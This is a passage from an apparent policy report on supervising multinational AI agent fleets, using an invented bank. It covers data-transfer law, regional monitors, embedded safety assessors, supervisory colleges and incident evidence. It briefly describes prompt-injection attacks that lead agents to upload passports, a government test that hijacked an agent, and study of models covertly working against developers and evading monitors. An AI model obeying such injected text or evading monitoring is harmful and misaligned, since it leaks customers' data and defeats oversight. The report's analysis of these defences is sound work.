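Conflicts with European law are often easier to resolve. The GDPR allows occasional transfers that are necessary for legal claims, though the EDPB interprets this narrowly. If the American client wanted a few German traces, the bank could remove irrelevant names and ask the judge for an order keeping the rest confidential. That might satisfy both laws, but the bank probably couldn't satisfy both if the client demanded every trace from the past year.

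### Sending traces abroad

Even without a demand, the bank moves records abroad whenever an agent calls the model in the United States or a foreign vendor checks a trace. Each of these is a transfer under the GDPR, and letting someone read the data from abroad can count as one too. In 2025 Ireland's data-protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data without adequate protection, and TikTok appealed.

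Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) describes the two main ways to transfer personal data out of the EU lawfully. In an adequacy decision, the European Commission declares that a country protects the data well enough for it to move there freely. Otherwise the sender needs safeguards, usually standard contractual clauses, which the Commission writes to bind the recipient to European rules. A contract can't bind a foreign government, so the sender must also assess whether local law would undermine the clauses.

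| Where the German customer's trace goes | Usual route |
|---|---|
| American host that has joined the EU-US framework | Adequacy decision |
| American monitoring vendor that hasn't joined | Standard clauses and an assessment of American law |
| Vendor in London | Adequacy decision for the United Kingdom |
| Vendor in Singapore | Standard clauses and an assessment of Singaporean law |
| Vendor in China | Standard clauses, with a much harder assessment because of state access to data |

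#### The EU-US framework

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework is the legal basis for the first row. The Commission adopted it in July 2023, after the EU's Court of Justice annulled two earlier deals, in 2015 and 2020, over American surveillance and Europeans' lack of remedies in American courts. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

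Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the third deal as well. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court, which the United States created to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance, isn't independent, and that American agencies collect data in bulk without enough control. The General Court upheld the deal on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. In May 2026, Scott wrote in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* that the court would hear the case no earlier than the end of the year. The case was still pending in November.

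A newer problem concerns the independence of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that enforces the framework against companies. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and the adequacy decision described the FTC as independent. But on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 places where the adequacy decision relies on the FTC, and calls on the European Commission to withdraw the decision. Max Schrems, who leads noyb's campaign, brought the cases that ended the two earlier deals. He was drafting another challenge but hadn't filed it by mid-November.

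American officials answer that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that most complaints end long before they reach it. According to Duball, a Commission official told a privacy conference that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. This is true of the FTC, but it doesn't fully answer noyb, because independent oversight of companies is also part of what makes a country's protection adequate. The ruling may also matter for surveillance, because the Data Protection Review Court is part of the American executive and its independence depends on a presidential order, which a president can change.

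The bank can keep using the framework for now. The EDPB asked the Commission in July to examine the ruling's effect, but Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026) notes that the framework remains valid until the Commission changes its decision or a court annuls it. An annulment could take effect at once, as it did in 2020, so the bank should already have standard clauses in its contract with the host. But Mondaq's *Trump v. Slaughter* reports Schrems's argument that the clauses are also weaker now, because many companies' assessments of American law assumed an independent FTC.

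Mistakes could also become more expensive. In January 2025, the General Court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man whose data it had unlawfully transferred to the United States (*Bindl v Commission*). *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026) suggests that the case could lead to large class actions. If 100,000 of the bank's customers each won €400, the bank would owe €40 million. But *Bindl* applied the separate data-protection law for EU institutions, and each customer would still have to show harm.

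### Data localisation

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside a country. China requires it of companies that run critical infrastructure, and controls what data other companies send abroad. Since March 2024, a company has needed a government security assessment before it sends abroad sensitive information about 10,000 or more people in a calendar year. Financial account information counts as sensitive, so a branch that handled 40 personal applications a day would reach 10,000 in 250 working days, or about a year. The rules exempt data that a company must send abroad to open a cross-border account for someone. It is doubtful whether this exemption covers a second copy sent to a monitor.

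The United States, too, has banned or restricted the sale and sharing of large sets of its residents' sensitive data with China and a few other countries, under a Justice Department rule in effect since April 2025. The bank therefore couldn't easily solve its problem by putting one monitor in China for the whole fleet.

The GDPR doesn't require companies to keep data in Europe, but European governments are increasingly concerned about who controls the servers. Storing data locally offers limited protection from the CLOUD Act if an American company runs the server. The Netherlands blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, whose cloud services support the Dutch national login system, and confirmed the decision in October 2026. There was no public evidence that American authorities had asked for the data, according to Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital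 ID procurement in focus*.

The American government objects to this approach. In a cable of 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to answer foreign criticism of the CLOUD Act. He complained that France's SecNumCloud security certificate and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act effectively exclude American companies from sensitive projects. The European Commission replied that its proposal balances European technological sovereignty with openness to like-minded partners.

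### A transfer that nobody planned

An agent that picks its tools while it works can send data to a destination nobody has checked. With ordinary software, a programmer chooses the destinations, so a lawyer can check them in advance.

Suppose the German customer's hospital letter is in Turkish. The agent searches a catalogue of tools, finds a translation service that runs in Singapore and has no contract with the bank, and sends it the letter. Within a second, the agent has sent health data abroad without standard contractual clauses or an assessment, and the bank is responsible as controller. The same can happen with an approved tool if its provider moves work to another country when its usual servers are busy.

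If one in 10,000 of the fleet's actions sent personal data to an unapproved country, the bank would make 50 unlawful transfers a day, or about 18,000 a year. It could hardly call so many transfers occasional and rely on the GDPR's narrow exceptions.

If an agent manages the bank's inbox and a foreign police force emails to request the file, the agent might send it. The EDPB says it doesn't matter what the foreign authority calls its request, so even an informal-looking email could come under Article 48. The agent should pass anything it receives from a public authority to a person.

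A check before each tool call, like the gate Navaie proposes, can stop most of these transfers. It has to look up which company receives the data and in which country the work happens, since the tool's name shows neither. It should also block the call if it can't determine the country. The bank would lose some useful tools, and some applications would have to wait for a person to approve a new tool.

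### The cost of splitting the monitor

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to keep every trace in its own region and run separate monitors for Germany, the United States, Singapore and China, but separate monitors can miss a pattern that is spread across regions. Suppose a suspicious pattern, such as an upload to an unfamiliar address just after an agent reads a company register, occurs three times in each region on one day, and monitors raise an alert at ten occurrences. A joint monitor would count twelve and raise an alert, but each regional monitor would count only three.

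Splitting also delays detecting slower attacks. If the pattern occurred once a day in each region and the monitors added up cases over two weeks, a joint monitor would raise an alert on the third day, after 12 cases, while the regional monitors would raise theirs on the tenth day, after 40 cases across all regions.

Lowering each region's threshold to three would catch the original example, but it would cause many more false alarms. Suppose the pattern also has innocent causes and normally appears about once a day in each region, at random. At least one region would then reach three on about 104 days a year. A joint monitor with a threshold of ten would raise a false alarm on about three days a year.

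Running four monitors also costs more. The two engineers who maintain the bank's monitoring cost $1,600 a day. If half their work must be done separately for each region, the bill rises to $4,000 a day. The extra $2,400 is about half what the bank spends each day on model checks and human review.

### Testing partial remedies

Instead of the traces, the bank could send something less revealing between regions, such as counts alone or signatures, which are descriptions of failures that staff have already confirmed. It could also send the same monitor to each region and leave the data where they are. The table shows how each remedy performs on the original example, on a pattern that nobody has defined, and on an attack that reaches one region after another.

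| Arrangement | Three cases of a listed pattern in each region | Pattern nobody has defined | Attack that moves between regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors | No alert | Probably no alert | Ten cases in each region, 40 in total |
| Counts only | Alert | Nothing to count | Alert after ten cases |
| Signatures only | No alert | Nothing to share | Ten cases, then the other regions can block it |
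| Same monitor in each region | No alert | Probably no alert | Ten cases in each region, 40 in total |
| Joint monitor | Alert | Possible alert | Alert after ten cases |

Counts work well in the original example because the threshold depends only on them. The regions can even hide their own counts. Frankfurt picks a secret number, say 500, adds its three cases and sends 503 to New York. New York, Singapore and China each add three and pass the total on, and Frankfurt subtracts 500 from the 512 it receives. It learns that the fleet had 12 cases, but not how many came from China.

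The total doesn't show what happened. One corporate group that applied in all four regions might account for every case, and staff in Frankfurt couldn't tell without details. To find out, staff in each region would have to open their own three cases and answer the same written questions. The total will also mean very little unless every region defines the pattern the same way.

Signatures are most useful against repeated attacks. If staff in Singapore find the hidden sentence that caused a passport upload, they can send the sentence and the attacker's address to the other regions without naming any customer. But an attacker can reword the sentence. Signatures also don't help in the original example, because no region has noticed anything to report. The address might also be personal data if it belongs to an identifiable person.

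Running a copy of the monitor where the data is stored lets it read full traces without moving them. Pseudonyms and sealed hardware can further limit what its operators learn. But separate copies alone don't help detect thinly spread patterns, because each copy has only three cases. The bank might also be unable to run the same monitor everywhere, because it already uses a local model in China. A Chinese monitor could label the same action differently, which would make the combined counts unreliable. The bank would have to test all four copies on the same planted attacks.

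Combining all three remedies makes sense, but they would still miss patterns that nobody has defined. Finding those usually requires comparing the traces themselves, because summaries of grouped activity would leave out a group of only three cases.

The bank could reduce this gap by pooling the traces of the German, American and Singaporean businesses under suitable safeguards and keeping only the Chinese traces separate. For listed patterns, it would still need China's count, because the other three regions have nine cases between them, one fewer than an alert requires.

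## Who can supervise a fleet that operates in many countries?

Even if the invented bank combines its regional counts, outsiders must rely on the bank's own claim that its monitoring works. The model's developer, the regulator in the bank's home country, independent assessors, or a group of national authorities could check that claim.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can compel | Whom it answers to |
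|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Calls to its model from every country, unless the contract limits what it keeps | Little, though it can close an account or change the model | Its owners, its customers and its home government |
| Deployer's home regulator | Whatever it can order the deployer to produce | Documents, inspections, changes and fines at home | Its own country's courts and legislature |
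| Independent assessors | What the company agrees to show them | Nothing | Their boards and funders, and the public if they can publish |
| Group of national authorities | What the members may lawfully share | Only what each member can order at home | Several governments at once |

### The developer

The American company that hosts the bank's model has the widest view. It might notice the same hidden instruction in documents from banks in three countries before any of the banks did, and it could change the model for all of them at once.

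A developer can also check whether tests predict how models behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. The models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, though one might expect them to behave better in tests. An outsider without production records couldn't have discovered this.

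The developer can provide valuable evidence, but it is poorly placed to make the final judgment. It doesn't see the bank's tools or the bank's Chinese business, and it has commercial reasons not to find fault with its own model or customers. It may also be slow to warn foreigners, as OpenAI was with the Medicare breach.

### The home regulator

The bank's financial supervisor has much more power over it. It can demand records, inspect the bank's Frankfurt offices, order changes and ultimately seek to have its licence withdrawn. Under the AI Act, financial supervisors will normally also enforce the rules on high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services.

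The supervisor has less power over the model's host. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European authorities oversee technology companies that they designate as critical to finance. They can demand information from these companies and fine those that refuse, but need a company's consent to inspect its premises outside the EU. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies. Most were cloud and IT firms, and none was a specialist AI developer.

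A developer's home authorities can go further than foreign ones. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, calling the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A Californian court can order OpenAI's staff to testify, which an Australian parliamentary committee could not do.

Governments can also test agents before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the company's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two new flaws and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Because CAISI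 examined a released product, its test was closer to the conditions of a customer's fleet than most outside testing is. However, OpenAI took part voluntarily.

Home regulators have two weaknesses. First, they answer to people at home, so a German supervisor has little reason to spend its budget addressing harm in Singapore. Second, many deployers have no specialist supervisor. For example, a furniture retailer with 1,000 agents needs no licence that a regulator could withdraw.

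### Independent assessors

Outside assessors used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants embedded assessors, who work inside the AI company with the same access as employees. In September 2026 Anthropic promised this kind of access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

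On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model, samples of its attempts, and the monitor's records for that run |
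| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

METR may assess OpenAI's monitors again, but the two organizations had not agreed on the scope. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.

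#### What they may publish

Publication rights have improved during the year. In June, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve a post about GPT-5.6 Sol before METR (2026) could publish it. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring under escort, using devices that stayed on the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

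The November terms are more open. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let the team publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

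Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give the complete version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes about access.

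#### Is this what OpenAI promised?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

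OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some restrictions also have a reasonable purpose, because AI companies worry that assessors could take secrets to rivals.

The restriction on staff seems more damaging than the redactions. Readers can allow for a redaction if they know about it, but an assessor who never meets the engineer who saw the problem may not know that anything is missing. Apollo can suggest people for the approved list, but only if it already knows whom to ask for. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, reportedly over how they shared information with outsiders. Other employees may be more careful as a result.

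By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Whoever is right about the agreement, the dispute shows how weak an assessor is when its access depends on the company's consent, since Apollo can complain in public or leave but can't compel OpenAI to show it anything.

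Less is public about Anthropic's terms. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reports that the assessment increased concern about AI systems building their successors. Like OpenAI's pilots, it covered the developer's own work.

#### Could assessors cover customers' fleets?

These assessments cover training and internal use, so they provide little information about the invented bank. An assessor could find that a model behaves well at OpenAI without learning that the bank gives its agents too many permissions or that its reviewers clear alerts too quickly. To check the bank, an assessor would need its traces, a legal basis for reading customers' data, and permission to plant attacks.

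There are also too few assessors. Business Standard reported that METR had about 35 employees and was struggling to hire more, although it had secured commitments of about $71 million. If every assessment took six people four months, 35 people working on nothing else could complete about 17 a year. METR has requested 400 million tokens a minute to search the records of just one laboratory.

AI agents can do some of the analysis, but not yet reliably. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

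Company auditors have a stronger position than AI assessors because the law requires many companies to have an audit and to give the auditor information. AI assessors would need a similar right of access, and standard terms so that a company couldn't choose whichever assessor asked for the least. The AI Evaluator Forum already publishes a standard for reporting an assessment's conditions, which Transluce will use in its final report.

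### A lead authority, as in data protection

Under the GDPR, one data protection authority already leads the supervision of a company that operates in several EU countries. This is normally the authority where the company has its main establishment, so for the bank in Frankfurt it is the authority of the German state of Hesse. If a French customer complained about the bank's agents, the French authority would pass the case to the Hesse authority, which would investigate and send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They would have four weeks to object. If the Hesse authority rejected a serious objection, the EDPB would settle the dispute with a binding decision.

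This gives the bank one main regulator instead of 27, but it can be very slow. In May 2018, noyb filed complaints about how Facebook and Instagram justified using personal data for advertising. Ireland led the cases because Meta has its European headquarters there, and it reached its final decisions on 31 December 2022, more than four and a half years later. Ireland's draft had accepted Meta's legal argument and proposed a fine of up to €36 million for Facebook. Other authorities objected, the EDPB overruled Ireland, and the fine rose to €210 million. The dispute corrected the result but added more than a year.

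The EU adopted a reform in November 2025 that applies from 2 April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to send the others a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. A simpler procedure will take 12 months. Fifteen months is much shorter than four years, but the invented fleet would take about 230 million actions in that time, and the bank might replace its model before the case ended.

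To cover agents properly, a lead authority would need power over harm that involves no personal data, such as an agent deleting a company's files. It would also need to be able to act within hours. The GDPR lets other authorities take urgent measures in their own territory for up to three months, and supervising agents would require a similar power that applies across the whole EU. Even then, the system would stop at the EU's borders, so the authority in Hesse could lead for France but not for Singapore, which has never agreed to follow it.

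### Home and host supervisors, as in banking

Banking supervisors have tried to solve this problem for banks that operate in many countries. In June 1974, German authorities closed the Herstatt bank in the middle of a trading day, and foreign banks that had already paid it German marks never received the dollars it owed them. In 1975 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, began to divide responsibility for international banks. The supervisor in a bank's home country oversees the whole group. Supervisors in the other countries where it operates oversee its local business, and they have more power over a subsidiary than over a branch.

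The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) hid enormous fraud until regulators closed it in 1991, because no supervisor could see the whole group. BCCI's holding company was in Luxembourg, its second main company was in the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. The Basel Committee responded by requiring every international bank to have a home supervisor able to oversee the entire group.

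Supervisors of a large bank now also meet in a college, where they exchange information, compare their views of the bank's risks and plan for emergencies. A college usually has no power of its own, so its members coordinate how they use the powers they already have. But EU law requires the members of some colleges to seek joint decisions on matters such as capital.

For the invented bank, this model would be fairly easy to extend. Its German supervisor could put the fleet on the college's agenda, check the monitoring system as a whole, and share the results of planted attacks with supervisors in Singapore and the United States. Each host supervisor could examine the agents that serve its own country's residents. The members would need a common definition of a serious agent incident, people who can read traces, and an agreement on which records they may exchange. China would be the hardest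 member to include because it limits sending data abroad.

Companies outside finance would first need a home supervisor. It would be better to choose one in the country where the people who can stop the agents work than in the country of registration, because a company could register wherever supervision was weakest. A supervisory college couldn't include every country that a fleet touches, since an agent may visit websites in dozens of countries in an hour. Countries where the fleet serves many customers or could cause serious damage might join, and the others could receive alerts.

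Host countries would still need a way to protect themselves. In 2008 about 300,000 British savers had money in Icesave, the online branch of an Icelandic bank that Iceland supervised. When the bank failed, Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze its British assets. A host country that can't rely on an agent's home supervisor might want the power to order local services to block the whole fleet. Reliable agent identifiers would let those services block the fleet without blocking the operator's human staff.

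### Why evidence travels slowly

Supervisors can share information through a college, but police who need evidence for a trial usually have to use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect it. Suppose Singapore's police want the trace of the bank's agent that broke into the company register. They prepare a request, and Singapore's central authority sends it to the German government. German officials check it and pass it to a local prosecutor, who may need a court order to get the records from the bank. The trace then goes back through the same offices.

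Officials at each stage may check that the conduct is a crime in both countries and that the request is specific enough. They may send it back for more detail or a better translation. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In that time, the hypothetical fleet would take about 150 million actions, and the bank could lawfully have deleted the trace after six months.

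The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime offers a partial solution. Through 24-hour contact points, one member can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while the first prepares a full request. Germany, the United States and Australia are members, but China is not. Preservation protects evidence from loss and doesn't disclose it to anyone, so it needs fewer safeguards than disclosure and suits agents well.

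Direct requests are faster. Under its agreement with the United States, Australia can send orders for data in serious criminal cases straight to American providers. But these orders cannot target American persons or companies, so Australia couldn't use them to investigate OpenAI. The EU's new evidence orders are also fast, but they don't apply to the bank.

Some of the delay protects people, because without these checks a government could use a false accusation to get a dissident's records from abroad. Regulators can sometimes avoid the delay by exchanging less sensitive facts. For example, Singapore could send Germany the attacker's web address within minutes and request the customer's file later. Securities regulators have a broader arrangement, a common memorandum under which they have shared trading and bank records since 2002. More than 120 authorities have joined it.

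### Powers and promises in late 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has some of the strongest powers over developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also cover foreign companies that sell models in the EU.

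Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. They may sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, a signatory should send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office could therefore investigate the American company that hosts the bank's model. National authorities would still supervise the bank's own agents, so they and the AI Office would have to share what they found.

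The White House Accord of September 2026 has no comparable force. In it, six American technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its November assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. Nobody can enforce the accord itself, but American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public, and a regulator might argue that breaking a promise was deceptive.

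Also in September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if agents from one country disrupted power stations in the other and the victim suspected a deliberate attack. But it doesn't give either government the right to inspect the other's companies, and it won't help a Singaporean customer whose passport the bank has leaked.

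Other arrangements are for sharing information about companies' practices. Government testing bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain, Singapore and the EU, formed a network in 2024, and some of them have jointly tested agents for data leaks and security flaws. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) hosts a voluntary scheme in which developers answer the same questions about managing risk. In an answer published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a developer says that tests by the American and British institutes and by METR and Apollo inform its review of new models. Such answers help outsiders compare policies, but they don't show what particular agents have done.

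The OECD has also proposed a common format for incident reports, which would make reports from different countries comparable but wouldn't oblige anyone to report. No worldwide body receives reports of agent incidents and passes them to the countries affected, so a victim still depends on the company or on a government that happens to know about the incident.

### Should regulators run monitors themselves?

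A regulator could also read traces with its own software instead of relying on companies' reports. Like a joint monitor for the bank's regions, the software could find patterns spread too thinly for any one company to notice, such as agents at ten banks each sending one passport to the same address. It would also find incidents that companies prefer not to report.

American stock markets have a precedent in the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records orders and trades in shares and options so that regulators can reconstruct an event across many brokers and exchanges. Regulators ordered the industry to build it after prices briefly collapsed in May 2010. But its budget for 2025 was about $250 million, and critics challenged it in court as mass surveillance. In February 2025, the regulator stopped requiring brokers to report customers' names, addresses and birth years.

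Investigating flags could cost a regulator far more than running the model checks that raise them. Suppose a regulator watched 500 fleets like the invented bank's. At the prices assumed earlier, the two model checks would cost about $37 million a year. The 52,000 cases a day that reached people would need almost 5,000 full-time reviewers, at a cost of about $850 million a year. The regulator would have to either set a much higher threshold for flags, and miss more problems, or send most cases back to the companies.

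If the regulator published how its monitor worked, attackers could practise against it, but if it kept the monitor secret, companies could not easily challenge a wrong flag and the public could not tell what officials were looking for. A central store of traces would also give the state dangerous access to people's lives and be a very attractive target for spies. Other countries would probably refuse to let one government's monitor read their residents' data.

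An official monitor might make companies less careful. A bank could treat the regulator's silence as proof that its agents were safe. If every bank relied on the same official monitor, the problems it missed would go unnoticed at all of them.

Regulators can get much of the benefit of monitoring without reading every trace. They could require companies to send counts of certain patterns, and ask for individual traces only when the total looked suspicious. They could also plant attacks in companies' fleets, much as financial authorities in the EU already require selected firms to undergo realistic hacking tests at least every three years. If a regulator planted 100 attacks and a bank's checks caught 81, the true catch rate for attacks of that kind would probably be within about 8 percentage points of 81 percent. The regulator would learn this without opening any real customer's file. The test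 wouldn't cover kinds of attack that the regulator hadn't thought of, so the regulator would still need some access to real traces after a serious incident.
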